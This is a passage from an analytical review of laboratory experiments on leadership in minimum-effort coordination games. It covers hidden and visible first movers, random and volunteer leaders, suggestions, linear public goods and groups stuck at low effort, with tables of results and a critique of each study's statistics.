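Effort was about one level higher when the players chose in order than when they chose simultaneously. Virtual observability predicts a difference in this direction, but if every group had followed the rule, the average would have been 7. Weber and colleagues conclude that timing affected behaviour, "but not substantially". They also varied the order in an ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. There the order had a small effect on the smallest offer responders would accept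 and hardly any on the offers.

### Whether the past made the first mover visible

Li noticed that in this design a choice stays hidden for only one round. By the start of the second round, everyone knows what the first mover chose in the first round, and she still moves first. She can therefore accept an early loss to show the others what she will do next, and under the mild schedule a single later round at the highest effort would make up for it. Li argued that this chance to signal, rather than the order of choosing, raised effort.

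To test this, he first repeated the original experiment in November 2005, with students at Shanghai University of Finance and Economics. Each session had 24 students in fixed groups of three. They played ten rounds, more than in the original, and saw the results after each. Every student kept the same place in the order. The results were close to the original ones, and average effort was again about one level higher when the students chose in order.

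In May 2006 Li ran the ordered game with random rematching. Nine students formed three new groups each round, and the first mover could change from round to round. The average choice was 3.3 in the first round and kept falling, to about 1.2 over the last three rounds. The group minimum was above 1 in only two of the 30 plays. Li concluded that the effect of timing vanishes when the groups are not fixed.

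Li's data support a weaker conclusion. Nine people who keep meeting one another count as one independent observation, and one or two cautious students could have pulled down all three groups within a few rounds. A bigger problem is that Li did not run a simultaneous three-player game with random rematching, so he could compare the rematched groups only with fixed ones. Rematching alone can lower effort, as the pairs in the 1990 experiments showed. The nine students' low effort shows that a hidden order is not enough to lift a rematched group, but it does not show whether the order helped a little.

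Two details still favour Li. First, such a small pool should have made coordination easier, because when nine people are sorted at random into threes, a player keeps at least one of his two partners from one round to the next almost half the time. Second, players had no history to go on in the first round, so if virtual observability is right about the effect of knowing the order, that effect should have appeared then. The first-round average was 3.3, which is below the middle of the scale.

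Li also ran a treatment in which students in fixed groups were labelled first, second and last mover for the whole experiment but chose simultaneously. Li gives no figures for this treatment, but writes that effort rose by as much as it had in the experiment by Weber and colleagues. This is hard to square with virtual observability, because there was no earlier move for anyone to imagine having seen. Li's own account, which relies on a visible past, does not fully explain the result either, because students in the ordinary simultaneous groups also learned the results of past rounds and stayed about a level lower. Students probably also use the labels to decide whose past choices to follow. Three people who can all see the record may each wait for one of the others to raise effort, and calling one of them "first" suggests who should begin.

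Finally, Li tried a simpler stag hunt with 42 new students, who played in pairs with random rematching. Both players got 0.9 yuan if both chose high effort and 0.3 if both chose low. If they differed, the one who chose high got nothing and the other got 0.6. This is not quite a minimum-effort game, since a player who chooses low effort still earns more when the partner chooses high. As under the mild schedule, high effort earns more on average than low effort when the partner is more than 50 per cent likely to choose high. Here Li did run both conditions, and in the ordered one the computer picked a new first mover for each pair in every round.

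| Session | Students | Choices of high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden order, session 1 | 8 | 9% |
| Hidden order, session 2 | 12 | 29% |
| Simultaneous, session 1 | 10 | 41% |
| Simultaneous, session 2 | 12 | 8% |

Overall, students chose high effort 21 per cent of the time when they moved in order and 23 per cent of the time when they moved simultaneously. A test found no sign that moving in order helped, though Li points out that it treats all choices as independent, which they were not. Two sessions under the same rules differed by 20 percentage points in one condition and 33 in the other, so a ten-point effect could easily have gone unnoticed, although an effect large enough to move most pairs to the highest effort would have been hard to miss.

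In late 2025, Capra and colleagues had 108 students at the Claremont Colleges in California play several games once each. The students learned no results until the end, so earlier outcomes could not influence their choices. One game was the traveler's dilemma, in which two players each claim between 4 and 8 units. Both receive the lower claim, but if the claims differ, the lower claimant gets one unit more and the higher claimant one unit less. Each player gains by claiming slightly less than the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to claim 4.

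When one player claimed first but the other could not see the claim, first movers claimed 5.57 on average and second movers 6.14. Among first movers, 37 per cent claimed the minimum, compared with 15 per cent of second movers and 26 per cent of players in the simultaneous version. So the order of play can affect people who have no shared past, which Li's explanation does not cover. But virtual observability in its broader form, where first movers act as if the other player will see their choice and respond to it, predicts the opposite effect. First movers would expect to be undercut whatever they claimed, so they would claim 8 to keep the lower claim as high as possible. Capra and colleagues think that going first may instead make people reason more carefully about the game. They found no effect of order in a second game, in which one player invests money and the other decides how much to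 return.

Neither of these games rewards players for matching each other's effort, so the results carry over to the minimum-effort game only loosely. Li's explanation seems the better one for the extra level of effort in fixed groups of three, though confirming it would take many sessions of ordered and simultaneous play, both with rematching. Li concludes that in teams whose output depends on the lowest individual effort, a leader who works hard unseen will usually not be enough, unless the same people work together again and can look back at what she did.

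### Credit for the leader

Some of the same researchers also studied a leader who speaks instead of choosing first. In *The Illusion of Leadership* (1996), a working paper that led to a 2001 article, Weber, Camerer and colleagues had groups of two or ten play a coordination game for two or three rounds. They then picked one participant at random as leader and told this person to give a speech urging the others to choose the effort that would be best for everyone.

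The researchers predicted from earlier experiments without leaders that the small groups would succeed and the large ones would fail whatever the leader did, and this is what happened. Cartwright and colleagues describe the speech as effective in groups of two but not in groups of ten. This may overstate the leaders' effect, since pairs usually reach the top effort without a leader.

The participants made the same mistake more plainly, attributing the difference between small and large groups to the quality of their leaders. They credited the leaders of the pairs and blamed those of the groups of ten. The researchers had chosen the leaders at random, so there was no reason to expect better speakers in the pairs. They had expected this mistake because of the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what happens to people by their character and overlook their circumstances.

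In a second experiment in the 1996 paper, the large groups coordinated as well as the small ones, but the participants gave the second leader less credit than the first. Roberto Weber has since written more generally, in *The economics of effective leadership*, that luck and biases often decide whether a leader succeeds, and that many of the factors that matter are outside the leader's control. So in experiments with first movers, a group's success under a leader is evidence for leadership only if groups of the same size and with the same payoffs do worse without one.

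## Four players with a new first mover each round

Cartwright and colleagues made this comparison with groups of four, which usually sink to low effort when nobody leads. In 2009 they had 108 people at the University of Kent play on the mild schedule, in pounds instead of dollars, so a player who chose 1 was sure of 70 pence a round. Each group stayed together for ten rounds and played one of four games:

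- Four players, simultaneous: everyone chose at once.
- Four players, random leader: a fresh draw in every round made one player the leader. The other three saw her number and then chose at once.
- Four players, volunteer leader: whoever entered a number first became the leader for that round, and the other three saw the number before choosing at once.
- Three players, simultaneous: everyone chose at once.

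The three-player game is a baseline for measuring what leadership adds. If a leader helped only by giving each follower one fewer person's choice to guess, followers would behave like members of these three-player groups. Cartwright and colleagues predicted that groups of four with a leader would do better, because the leader's choice should also work as a signal and a focal point. They also expected volunteers to do better than randomly chosen leaders, which several public good experiments supported.

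After each round, players learned only their own earnings and the group minimum. This made the test hard for leaders, since groups often coordinate better when they can see everyone's choice. A player who chose the minimum can't tell from this feedback whether he alone is holding the group back. For the same reason, Feri, Gantner and colleagues (2022), in *Leading to Efficient Coordination*, expected such feedback to make learning harder. The instructions referred to "the person choosing first" and never used the word "leader".

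Ninety-six participants played all three four-player games, in one of the six possible orders and with new groups each time, which gave 24 groups per game. The other twelve played the three-player game three times in reshuffled trios, which gave 12 groups.

### From the first round to the tenth

Leaders made no difference to average effort in the first round. Choices were about the same in all four games, and a statistical test found nothing to tell them apart. The games then drew apart slowly, as average earnings show:

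| Game | Round 1 | Round 10 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four players, simultaneous | 55p | 69p | 69p |
| Four players, random leader | 61p | 83p | 74p |
| Four players, volunteer leader | 68p | 86p | 80p |
| Three players, simultaneous | 77p | 89p | 87p |

Without a leader, average effort in groups of four fell by about 0.15 of a level per round. With a leader, it held steady, and the group minimum rose by about a tenth of a level per round, or a little under one level over the whole game. By round 10, players with a leader were choosing clearly higher effort than players in the four-player simultaneous game and about the same effort as the trios. The prediction that groups with leaders would overtake the trios failed.

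All of these earnings are far below the £1.30 that each player would get if everyone chose the highest effort. Players in leaderless groups of four averaged a penny less than they would have earned by choosing 1 in every round.

Groups with leaders earned more in round 1 without choosing higher effort, which means that their players matched each other's choices more closely. Followers who saw a low number could avoid paying for a high one.

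Cartwright and colleagues point out that Weber and colleagues, and also Li, had found the same pattern in trios who chose in a known order without seeing earlier choices. Effort was no different in round 1 but about one level higher later. It is a little odd that a visible first choice added no more than a hidden one. The trios started from a higher and steadier level, though, so they had less room to improve.

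### What followers did after a 7

Leaders chose 7 in 162 of the 480 rounds played with a leader. After a 7, followers chose 5.48 on average, compared with 3.01 for players in the four-player simultaneous game and 4.23 for the trios. If the leader's move had only removed uncertainty about one player's choice, followers would have stayed near the trios' average.

Low choices by leaders lowered followers' choices. The researchers estimate that in round 1, followers chose higher numbers than members of a trio only if the leader had chosen more than 5. Twenty of the 48 leaders chose 7 in that round, but the 28 who chose less presumably offset the gains from those 20, which would explain why average effort was no higher with a leader.

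The gap between 5.48 and 3.01 overstates the effect of a 7 on followers, because leaders did not choose 7 at random. Leaders are more likely to choose 7 in a group that has just done well, where followers would have chosen fairly high numbers anyway. Cartwright and colleagues write that random leaders paid no attention to the previous round, but in their own regression, random leaders chose about 0.43 of a level higher for each extra level in the last group minimum, compared with about 0.60 for volunteers.

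The fairest comparison uses random leaders in round 1, because the group has no past yet and the draw has nothing to do with who the followers are. Followers who saw a random leader choose 7 in round 1 averaged 4.81, against 4.23 in the simultaneous groups of four and 4.33 in the trios. The difference is about half a level, a fifth of the headline gap. Among people playing their first game of the session, the averages are 4.40, 4.03 and 3.50 respectively, but that leaves only four leaders and twelve followers.

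With both kinds of leader pooled, followers in round 1 chose 5.17 on average after a 7. The difference from both simultaneous games is statistically significant, so followers do respond. The experiment can't separate how much of the larger gap in later rounds comes from the leaders and how much comes from good groups producing confident leaders.

### Groups that hit the bottom

Cartwright and colleagues put more weight on recovery. For each group whose minimum had been 1 in at least one round, they checked whether the minimum later rose.

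| Game | Groups | Minimum of 1 at least once | Later reached 5 or more | Later reached 7 | Minimum of 1 in all ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four players, simultaneous | 24 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Four players, random leader | 24 | 20 | 9 | 1 | 6 |
| Four players, volunteer leader | 24 | 17 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Three players, simultaneous | 12 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 37 groups with leaders that fell to the lowest effort level, 12 later reached a minimum of 5 or more. None of the 26 groups without leaders that fell that low did. (Cartwright and colleagues report 26, but the groups in their table add up to 24.) Among groups of four, 12 of 37 with leaders recovered to that level, compared with none of 19 without leaders. If leaders had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance about three times in a thousand, though this calculation treats the groups as independent and many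 of them shared members.

The paper adds that in all twelve groups the minimum rose to 5 because a leader had chosen 6 or 7. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the leader's own effort counts toward the minimum, so a group can't reach 5 unless its leader chooses at least 5.

Better evidence comes from round 2. In some groups, the minimum in round 1 was 1, but the next leader still chose 7. Followers in these groups averaged 4.67, while players in simultaneous groups of four with the same bad start averaged 2.68. The 4.67 average comes from only 24 followers and eight leaders, but the groups had had just one round to sort themselves into good and bad. By round 10 the same comparison gives 4.81 against 1.94.

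One round with a minimum of 1 doesn't mean a group has settled into the low-effort equilibrium. A single cautious player can produce that minimum even if the other three choose 7, and 14 of the 24 simultaneous groups of four had a minimum of 1 in the very first round. The test for recovery is just as loose, because a group passes it with one round at 5, whatever happens next. Only three of the 37 groups ever got back to 7.

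Groups whose minimum was 1 in all ten rounds fit the word "stuck" much better. Ten of the 24 simultaneous groups of four (42 per cent) were stuck in this sense, compared with ten of the 48 groups with a leader (21 per cent). With so few groups, a gap of that size could just about be luck. Leaders probably halved the rate of lasting failure, and they clearly made it easier to recover from a bad round. Every group with a leader had one from its first round, so the experiment didn't test whether introducing a leader helps a group that has already failed without one.

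### Why leaders held back

A leader who chooses 7 earns at least the sure 70 pence only if her lowest follower chooses 4 or more. The table gives average earnings in pence after each choice by the leader and the number of rounds in which leaders made that choice.

| Leader's choice | Random: rounds | Leader earned | Each follower earned | Volunteer: rounds | Leader earned | Each follower earned |
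|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 70 | 65 | 57 | 70 | 63 |
| 2 | 13 | 65 | 67 | 15 | 67 | 62 |
| 3 | 17 | 62 | 67 | 21 | 68 | 74 |
| 4 | 27 | 67 | 74 | 23 | 88 | 89 |
| 5 | 28 | 75 | 82 | 16 | 65 | 76 |
| 6 | 18 | 93 | 99 | 24 | 78 | 88 |
| 7 | 78 | 64 | 81 | 84 | 82 | 95 |

A random leader who chose 7 earned 64 pence on average, 6 pence less than she would have earned for certain by choosing 1. Her followers earned 81 pence each on average. The average follower chose 5.24, but the leader's pay depended on the lowest choice in the group. Her 64 pence implies that the lowest follower chose about 3.7 on average, just under the 4 she needed to match the payoff from choosing 1.

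She still earned around 21 pence more than a player who chose 7 without being seen, who averaged 43 pence in the simultaneous game of four. Some of that difference may come from leaders choosing 7 in the better groups rather than from being visible.

The three followers together gained much more than the leader lost. They earned 48 pence more in total after a random leader chose 7 than after one chose 1. Leaders who chose 6 earned the most, at 93 pence, but leaders made that choice in only 18 rounds, probably in groups that were already doing well.

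Followers also made mistakes when they had nothing left to guess. Once a leader has chosen 1, the minimum is 1 whatever anyone else does, so a follower who chooses more only loses money. He can't be trying to encourage the others, because nobody will see his number. Yet followers earned 65 pence when a random leader chose 1 and 63 pence when a volunteer did, which means that they chose about 1.5 and 1.7 on average. Some of the failure to match a leader's 7 may come from the same carelessness, and one careless follower out of three is enough to lower the minimum.

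In the University of Kent's *Workplace leaders need to set good example to inspire others* (2013), a press release about the study, Cartwright says choosing low effort was the safe option for leaders and recommends rewarding them for their own performance, not their team's. On these figures, a bonus of only 6 pence for each 7 would have brought random leaders level, on average, with the sure payoff from low effort. Leaders who dislike risk would want more, though, and followers might see a 7 as a weaker signal if the leader was paid to choose it.

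### Volunteers

Volunteers who chose 7 earned 82 pence, 12 more than the safe amount, and their followers earned 95. The lowest choice among those followers averaged about 4.6. Cartwright and colleagues found no significant difference between the two kinds of leader in leaders' choices, followers' choices, group minimum or earnings, although the volunteers' results at first seem to fit their prediction. If anything, fewer groups recovered from a bad round with volunteers (3 of 17) than with the other kind of leader (9 of 20).

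Leaders who volunteered were hardly bolder than leaders picked at random. Random leaders chose 7 in 78 of 240 rounds and 1 in 59. Volunteers chose 7 in 84 rounds and 1 in 57.

Cartwright and colleagues explain this with a model in which a player volunteers to set a high example only if she trusts the followers but doubts other leaders. A player who trusts both does better to wait. If all such players wait, the first mover may be someone who intends to choose 1 and doesn't care whether he leads. The random draw sometimes forces a trusting player to go first, which the volunteer game never does.

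The rules of the volunteer game may have made this worse. The first person to enter a number became the leader, whether or not they wanted to lead, and a player who had settled on 1 had no reason to wait. Cartwright and colleagues do not report how long volunteers took, so this is only a guess.

A companion experiment gives some idea of who volunteers. In *Selfish or servant leadership*, Gillet, Cartwright and van Vugt (2010) had 80 students play the volunteer game with the same payoffs, then fill in questionnaires, one of which asked them to divide imaginary sums of money between themselves and a stranger. Those who mostly split the money equally had gone first in 2.9 of the ten rounds on average, and those who mostly favoured themselves in 1.0. Leaders earned 72 pence a round and followers 78. Everyone in a group benefits equally from the minimum, so the gap comes entirely from the leaders'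 extra effort. Gillet and colleagues call this "servant leadership" because leaders serve the group at their own expense.

Their test of the pay gap treats 800 payoffs as separate observations, but these come from 20 groups playing ten rounds each, so the test overstates how certain the gap is. The 2013 paper found no significant difference between leaders' and followers' earnings. It is also unclear whether the companion paper is a separate confirmation. The researchers date the two experiments to March 2008 and 2009, but report the same average earnings for both, £8.82, and don't explain whether the experiments share any data.

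Volunteers did not choose higher numbers than leaders picked by a draw, even though one might expect them to if generous people volunteer more often. The companion study found no personality trait associated with choosing a high number as a leader. Being willing to go first seems to be different from being willing to open with a 7.

### Were the leaders at fault?

Cartwright and colleagues conclude that leadership fell short mainly because leaders did not make enough high choices, since followers responded to the ones they made. In round 1, leaders chose no higher than players in the simultaneous games. By round 10 they chose higher than players in leaderless groups of four, but still no higher than players in leaderless groups of three. In their abstract, however, Cartwright and colleagues write that efficiency was low in most groups "despite the efforts of leaders", and a few groups did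 stay at 1 for all ten rounds although their leaders chose 7 several times.

The trio benchmark is shaky. It rests on twelve people in a single session, who met each other repeatedly in reshuffled groups, so two or three unusually bold or timid people could have moved it a good deal. Comparisons among the four-player games are more reliable because the same 96 people played all three, so differences between the games can't come from differences between the players. What those people learned in one game could have carried over to the next, but the researchers varied the order and found no sign that it mattered. Using only the first game of each session avoids the problem and leaves eight groups of four per game. In that smaller sample, followers after a first move of 7 averaged 4.39 over the ten rounds, against 2.86 in simultaneous groups of four and 3.84 in trios. The advantage over the trios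 shrinks from 1.25 levels to about half a level, which is much weaker evidence that followers responded to the high first choice.

The payoffs make it even harder to blame the leaders. A random leader who chose 7 lost money on average because one of her three followers usually chose a number below 4, so a leader who expects that and chooses 1 is making no mistake in that round. *It's Not Always the Leader's Fault* (2023) makes a related theoretical point. In its model, the leader and followers want exactly the same thing, but the leader may still choose the inefficient action because of the information her followers hold.

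The payoff table covers only one round, but these groups stayed together for ten. A leader who lifts the group in round 1 also gains in later rounds, mostly as a follower. At worst, choosing 7 costs her 60 pence once. If it took the group to 7 for the whole game, she would gain £6, so a selfish leader in round 1 should try it if she thinks the chance of that is better than about one in eleven. Full success was about that rare, since only three of the 37 groups that had fallen to the lowest effort later reached 7, even for a single round. But partial success would also earn her something. I think choosing 7 is a close decision for a selfish leader early in the game and a bad bet near the end.

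It is unclear who was at fault, because this experiment recorded only how followers responded to the numbers they saw, not what those in badly led groups would have done after a 7. Dong and colleagues later asked followers how they would respond to every possible choice, under the harsh schedule, and blame both sides. Some leaders held back, and a sizeable minority of followers never followed.

Cartwright and colleagues also write that leadership can work if leaders persistently set a good example. In their random-leader game, no single player could do this, because each had a one in four chance of leading in any round. If a player led with 7, someone else would most likely lead the next round. Random leaders chose 7 about a third of the time. If they had done so independently, a group would have had about a 19 per cent chance of three leaders in a row choosing 7 at some point in its ten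 rounds.

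## Larger groups with one fixed leader, compared with a linear public good

At Kent, a new draw or a new race to enter a number decided the leader in every round. *Effective leadership across economic contexts* (Cooper, d'Adda and Weber, 2024) describes an experiment by Sahin, Eckel and Komai (2015) in which groups of six stayed together for twenty rounds under the same leader. Some groups played a minimum-effort game and others a linear public good game with matching payoffs, so the experiment also tests whether leaders do better when only the lowest contribution counts than when every contribution does. Cooper and colleagues know of very few other experiments that vary both the leadership and the way followers' efforts turn into pay.

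### Two games with matching payoffs

Sahin and colleagues recruited 480 students at Virginia Tech and the University of Texas at Dallas. Each student played only one game, under one condition, and chose a contribution from 0 to 9 in every round. Everyone in the groups with leaders first answered ten trivia questions, and the highest scorer in each group became its leader. The others knew how she had earned the position, which the researchers hoped would give her some authority, but they knew her only as "Player A". There were three conditions in each game:

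- No leader (8 groups): all six players chose at once.
- First mover (16 groups): the leader chose first, and the other five saw her number before choosing at once.
- Suggestion only (16 groups): the leader privately suggested a number to each of the others, and then all six chose at once. Nobody had to keep to the suggestion, including the leader.

After each round, players learned their earnings and either the lowest contribution (in the minimum-effort game) or the average contribution (in the linear game).

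In the linear game, each unit that a player gave cost him one unit and returned five-sixths of a unit to every member of the group, himself included. His payoff was therefore

a − (own contribution) + 5 × (group average),

where a is a fixed sum. Sahin and colleagues designed the minimum-effort game as a parallel to this one, which implies the same formula with the minimum in place of the average:

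a − (own contribution) + 5 × (group minimum).

On that reading, the benefit-cost ratio of the minimum-effort game is 5, compared with 2 at Kent. In the linear game, a player also gets back 5 for every extra 1 he gives if all six players give more together, but only 0.83 if he alone gives more.

The table shows what a player earns in each game, on top of the fixed sum.

| Situation | Minimum-effort game | Linear public good |
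|---|---|---|
| All six give 9 | 36 | 36 |
| The player gives 0, the other five give 9 | 0 | 37.5 |
| The player and four others give 9, one gives 0 | −9 | 28.5 |
| The player gives 9, the other five give 0 | −9 | −1.5 |
| All six give 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a ratio of 5, the potential rule puts the dividing line at five players, so a group of six should still fall to the lowest effort, but only just. If the others independently choose either 9 or 0, a player in the simultaneous game needs to be about 72 per cent sure that each of them will choose 9 before he does so himself. A follower who has seen the leader choose 9 needs to be about 67 per cent sure of each of the remaining four. In the groups of four at Kent, the corresponding figures were 79 and 71 per cent.

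Leading is also safer here than at Kent. A leader who chooses 9 earns more than she would by choosing 0 as long as her lowest follower chooses at least 2. At Kent, a leader who chose 7 needed her lowest follower to choose 4 to break even.

### What leaders added

| Condition | Minimum-effort game: average contribution | Average pay | Linear game: average contribution | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
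| No leader | 4.49 | $5.87 | 6.14 | $13.23 |
| First mover | 7.15 | $13.83 | 6.67 | $14.13 |
| Suggestion only | 7.53 | $13.23 | 6.63 | $14.05 |

In the minimum-effort game, both kinds of leader raised contributions by around three levels out of nine compared with leaderless groups. Sahin and colleagues tested these differences on group averages, not individual choices, and found them statistically significant. The two kinds of leader did not differ significantly from each other. In the linear game, there were no significant differences between any of the three conditions.

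Groups whose leader only suggested a number gave more on average than groups with a first mover but earned 60 cents less per person, so they must have wasted more effort above the group minimum. The earnings allow a rough estimate of this waste. A fixed sum of 9 units a round, at 2 cents a unit, gives the reported pay in the linear game to within 20 cents. If the same values hold in the minimum-effort game, the average group minimum was about 2 without a leader, 6.5 with a first mover and 6.3 with suggestions. By this estimate, players without a leader wasted about half of what they gave, and players with suggestions wasted about twice as much as players with a first mover. That makes sense, because a follower who has seen the leader's actual choice knows not to go above it.

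In the first round, groups with first movers contributed about as much as leaderless ones, as had the Kent groups and the trios with hidden first moves. Groups that received suggestions started slightly higher than leaderless groups, a marginally significant difference. First movers opened with 6.60 on average, whereas leaders who only made suggestions named 8.00. Sahin and colleagues think followers may have given more after a suggestion because naming a high number costs nothing. Dong and colleagues tried suggestions under the harsh schedule, where following one is far riskier.

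Leaders' behavior after the first round probably mattered more. Leaders who had contributed more than the group minimum did not lower their next contribution, and leaders' contributions rose slightly over the twenty rounds. Followers who had contributed more than the minimum did lower theirs, but they gave more when the leader contributed more. Leaders seem to have prevented the decline that occurred in groups without a leader.

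This persistence cost the leader little. If the lowest follower gives 4, a leader who gives 9 instead of 4 spends five extra units that round, and she recovers all of it if her example later raises the minimum by one level for a single round. At Kent, by contrast, a leader who chose 7 while her lowest follower chose 4 gave up 30 pence, and a one-level rise in the minimum for one round returned only 20. She also could not be sure of leading again.

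The two experiments differ in payoffs, group size, number of rounds and how leaders got the role, so we cannot conclude from them that a fixed leader works better than a changing one. Sahin and colleagues had no condition with a changing leader or a randomly chosen one, so we also cannot tell how much the quiz or the fixed role contributed. A smaller flaw in their comparison with leaderless groups is that, by their head counts, three of the four leaderless sessions of the minimum-effort game took place at Virginia Tech, while the sessions with leaders were evenly split between the two universities. A difference between the two student bodies could explain some of the effect, but hardly a gap of three effort levels.

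### Why followers gave less than leaders only in the linear game

| Game and condition | Leaders' average | Followers' average |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum-effort, first mover | 7.67 | 7.21 |
| Minimum-effort, suggestion only | 7.47 | 7.50 |
| Linear, first mover | 7.74 | 6.35 |
| Linear, suggestion only | 6.80 | 6.59 |

Followers gave significantly less than their leader only in the linear game with a first mover, where the gap was about 1.4 units. First movers gave nearly the same amount in both games, so the difference between the games came from the followers.

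In the minimum-effort game, even a selfish follower does best to match the leader if he expects the others to match her. In the linear public-good game, a follower always earns a sixth of a unit more by giving one unit less. A leader's gift of 9 units earns him 7.5 units but does not change this incentive, so she can appeal only to his sense of fairness or his wish to repay her.

The same difference affects how far followers can trust a leader's suggestion. In the minimum-effort game, as in Duffy and Feltovich's stag hunt, a leader has no reason to mislead the others. In the linear game she gains from every unit that others give, so a selfish leader would suggest 9 and give nothing, and followers have good reason to discount her suggestion.

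Sahin and colleagues note that choosing leaders by a quiz is risky because people who do well at a task may be less generous. This should matter little in the minimum-effort game, where even a selfish leader wants a high group minimum. In the linear game, a selfish leader could set a bad example, but the first movers there gave more than anyone else.

### Whether the linear game left any room for a leader

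Sahin and colleagues are cautious about the linear game because players gave about 7 out of 9 in the first five rounds without a leader, which left leaders little to add. They attribute the large contributions to the high return on each unit given, and cite an experiment by other researchers with a return of 0.75, in which players gave about 60 per cent of their money in the first round and 25 per cent after ten rounds.

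Giving one unit costs the giver a sixth of a unit after his own return, and the other five members together gain more than four. A player who values each of the others' gains at just over a twenty-fifth of his own will give everything. In the more usual four-person game, where each unit given returns half a unit to everyone, he would have to value their gains at more than a third of his own. So almost anyone with some concern for the group had reason to give from the start, and a leader had only the thoroughly selfish left to persuade. Sahin and colleagues describe much the same division, in which free-riders kept free-riding with or without a leader and did not discourage the cooperative players.

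Still, a high return can't fully explain the high giving. A return of 0.83 is not much above 0.75, yet in this game leaderless players gave 68 per cent on average over twenty rounds. The researchers suspect that their instructions drew attention to outcomes in which all six give the same amount, but they call this speculation.

The lack of room also explains only part of the contrast between the games. In the minimum-effort game, first movers closed 59 per cent of the 4.51 distance between leaderless groups and the top, compared with 19 per cent of a 2.86 distance in the linear game. Followers in the linear game stayed 1.4 units below a leader they could see, so they had room to give more.

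With only eight leaderless groups for comparison, the test could easily miss a real effect of half a unit. Cooper and colleagues cite other experiments in which a first mover did increase cooperation in public good games, and they repeat the caveat about high giving. On this evidence, a leader can probably raise contributions in a linear public good, but she can't make high contributions the selfish choice, as she can with high effort in the minimum-effort game when followers trust one another.

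### Leaders who talk, under different kinds of pay

Cooper and colleagues made a similar comparison with real work and with leaders who did not move first. Each group had three workers, who carried out a production task, and a fourth member who earned more when they produced more. In some groups the fourth member was an "active leader", who could send messages in her own words to any combination of workers throughout the work period. In others the fourth member was a "passive supervisor", who had the same pay but could not send messages. Because the leader did not do the production task, she could not show the workers her own effort and took no risk on their behalf.

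The passive supervisor controls for the possibility that workers try harder simply because somebody else benefits from their output, since both conditions include such a person. Weber, one of the three researchers, had earlier found that participants credited leaders for results that depended on group size. Here he and his colleagues could compare groups with the same size and pay.

Workers were paid in one of three ways. Under revenue sharing, each worker's earnings depended on the group's average output, as in a public good game. Under weak-link pay, they depended on the lowest output in the group. Under tournament pay, workers earned more by producing more than their colleagues. An active leader had a large average effect on output only under weak-link pay.

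Their theoretical model helps to explain why. Each worker cares about his own pay, the cost of his effort and, with a weight G, the pay of his two colleagues. Let γ stand for the rate of pay, which the researchers set separately for each scheme. One more unit of output is then worth

- γ × (1 + 2G) / 3 to him under revenue sharing, whatever the others produce;
- γ × (1 + 2G) under weak-link pay if he alone has the lowest output, and nothing otherwise.

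Under revenue sharing, even a selfish worker puts in some effort, unlike a selfish player in the linear public good, because each extra unit of effort costs him more than the last. A leader can get more from him by making him care more about his colleagues, which raises G. Changing what he expects the others to produce doesn't help her, because his extra unit is worth the same whatever they do. Under weak-link pay, she can gain in both ways. If she convinces each worker that the other two will work hard, working hard becomes worthwhile for all three.

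Under tournament pay, a worker's extra output can only reduce his colleagues' pay, so a leader who makes him care about them may even lead him to produce less.

The messages partly fit this account. Leaders wrote about the group's earnings most often under weak-link pay, and compared workers with one another most often in tournaments. Cooper and colleagues interpret messages about group earnings as appeals to social feeling. Under weak-link pay, such messages may also remind workers that everyone earns more when the slowest worker speeds up, and the two effects are hard to tell apart.

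Independent raters judged the quality of each leader from her messages, using measures from leadership research. Leaders with higher ratings tended to get larger increases in output under all three kinds of pay, including the two where the average effect of a leader was small. Good leaders may therefore help under revenue sharing too, while under weak-link pay even an average leader makes a large difference.

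Cooper and colleagues also review two field experiments without a coordination problem, in which a leader's words had less predictable effects. People did simple online tasks alone, and nobody's pay depended on a colleague. In one experiment, performance pay lowered productivity, and a motivational message from a leader reversed the drop. In the other, performance pay raised output, and motivational messages could reduce it unless they used a broad range of charismatic techniques.

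### Groups of ten

Leading by example is harder in a group of ten than in a group of six, because seeing the leader's choice hardly reduces how much a follower must trust each of the other followers. What players know about the group's past could matter more.

Irlenbusch, Danilov and Coelho, in *Hierarchy Design and Coordination*, had teams of ten play the minimum-effort game repeatedly. They varied whether teams were flat or hierarchical and what members learned about past levels of coordination. They report that "flat hierarchies improve coordination particularly if the information policy is the right one".

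The study provides little evidence about first movers. The summary of it gives no figures, does not describe what a leader could do, and does not identify the right policy. The study seems never to have been published in a journal, as Irlenbusch (2023) does not list it among the publications in his *Curriculum Vitae*.

The result is at least plausible given Weber's growing groups, which also did better when newcomers had seen the record. But a record helps only if it is good, because a team that learns its past minimums were low has a reason to expect low minimums again. A leader who wants to start afresh might then do better if nobody sees the record.

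### Experiments since 2018

No one appears to have directly replicated Sahin and colleagues' minimum-effort game. Since 2018, experimenters have mostly studied leaders who send messages, or leaders in other games.

*Let's (Not) Escalate This! Leadership and Communication in a Group Contest* (Heine and Riedl, 2025) compares leading by example with transactional leadership, which generally means leading through rewards and penalties. Its groups compete against each other, so players must coordinate both within and between groups. A first mover who raises her group's effort may provoke the rival group to raise its own, and both groups can end up worse off. A minimum-effort game has no rival group, so a group that follows its leader to the highest effort gains without making anyone else worse off.

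## Groups already stuck at low effort

At Kent and in the Virginia and Texas experiment, every group with a leader had one from its first round. A group that has already spent many rounds at the lowest effort is a harder case, because its members have watched each other hold back. Dong and colleagues gave some groups a leader at the start and others only after ten rounds. None of the stuck groups that got a late leader made a lasting recovery.

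### Early leaders and late leaders

The experimenters had 252 students at the University of Nottingham play in groups of four on the harsh schedule. The instructions described each group as four employees of a firm with a 40-hour week, each deciding how many hours to spend on "Activity A". A player who chose 0 hours was sure of 200 points a round. Groups stayed the same throughout, and players did not know what the second block of ten rounds would involve until it began.

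Leaders were chosen at random and kept the role for a whole block. In about half of the groups the leader moved first, and in the rest she only suggested a number and was free to choose a different one. After every round, players saw all four efforts, ranked and without names. Students at Nottingham could therefore tell whether one person or three had chosen low effort, whereas players at Kent had seen only the group minimum.

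| Groups | Number | Leader present | Minimum above 0 in round 10 | Minimum above 0 in round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late leader | 30 | Rounds 11–20 | 3 | 3 |
| Early leader | 28 | Rounds 1–10 | 9 | 5 |
| No leader | 5 | Never | 0 | 0 |

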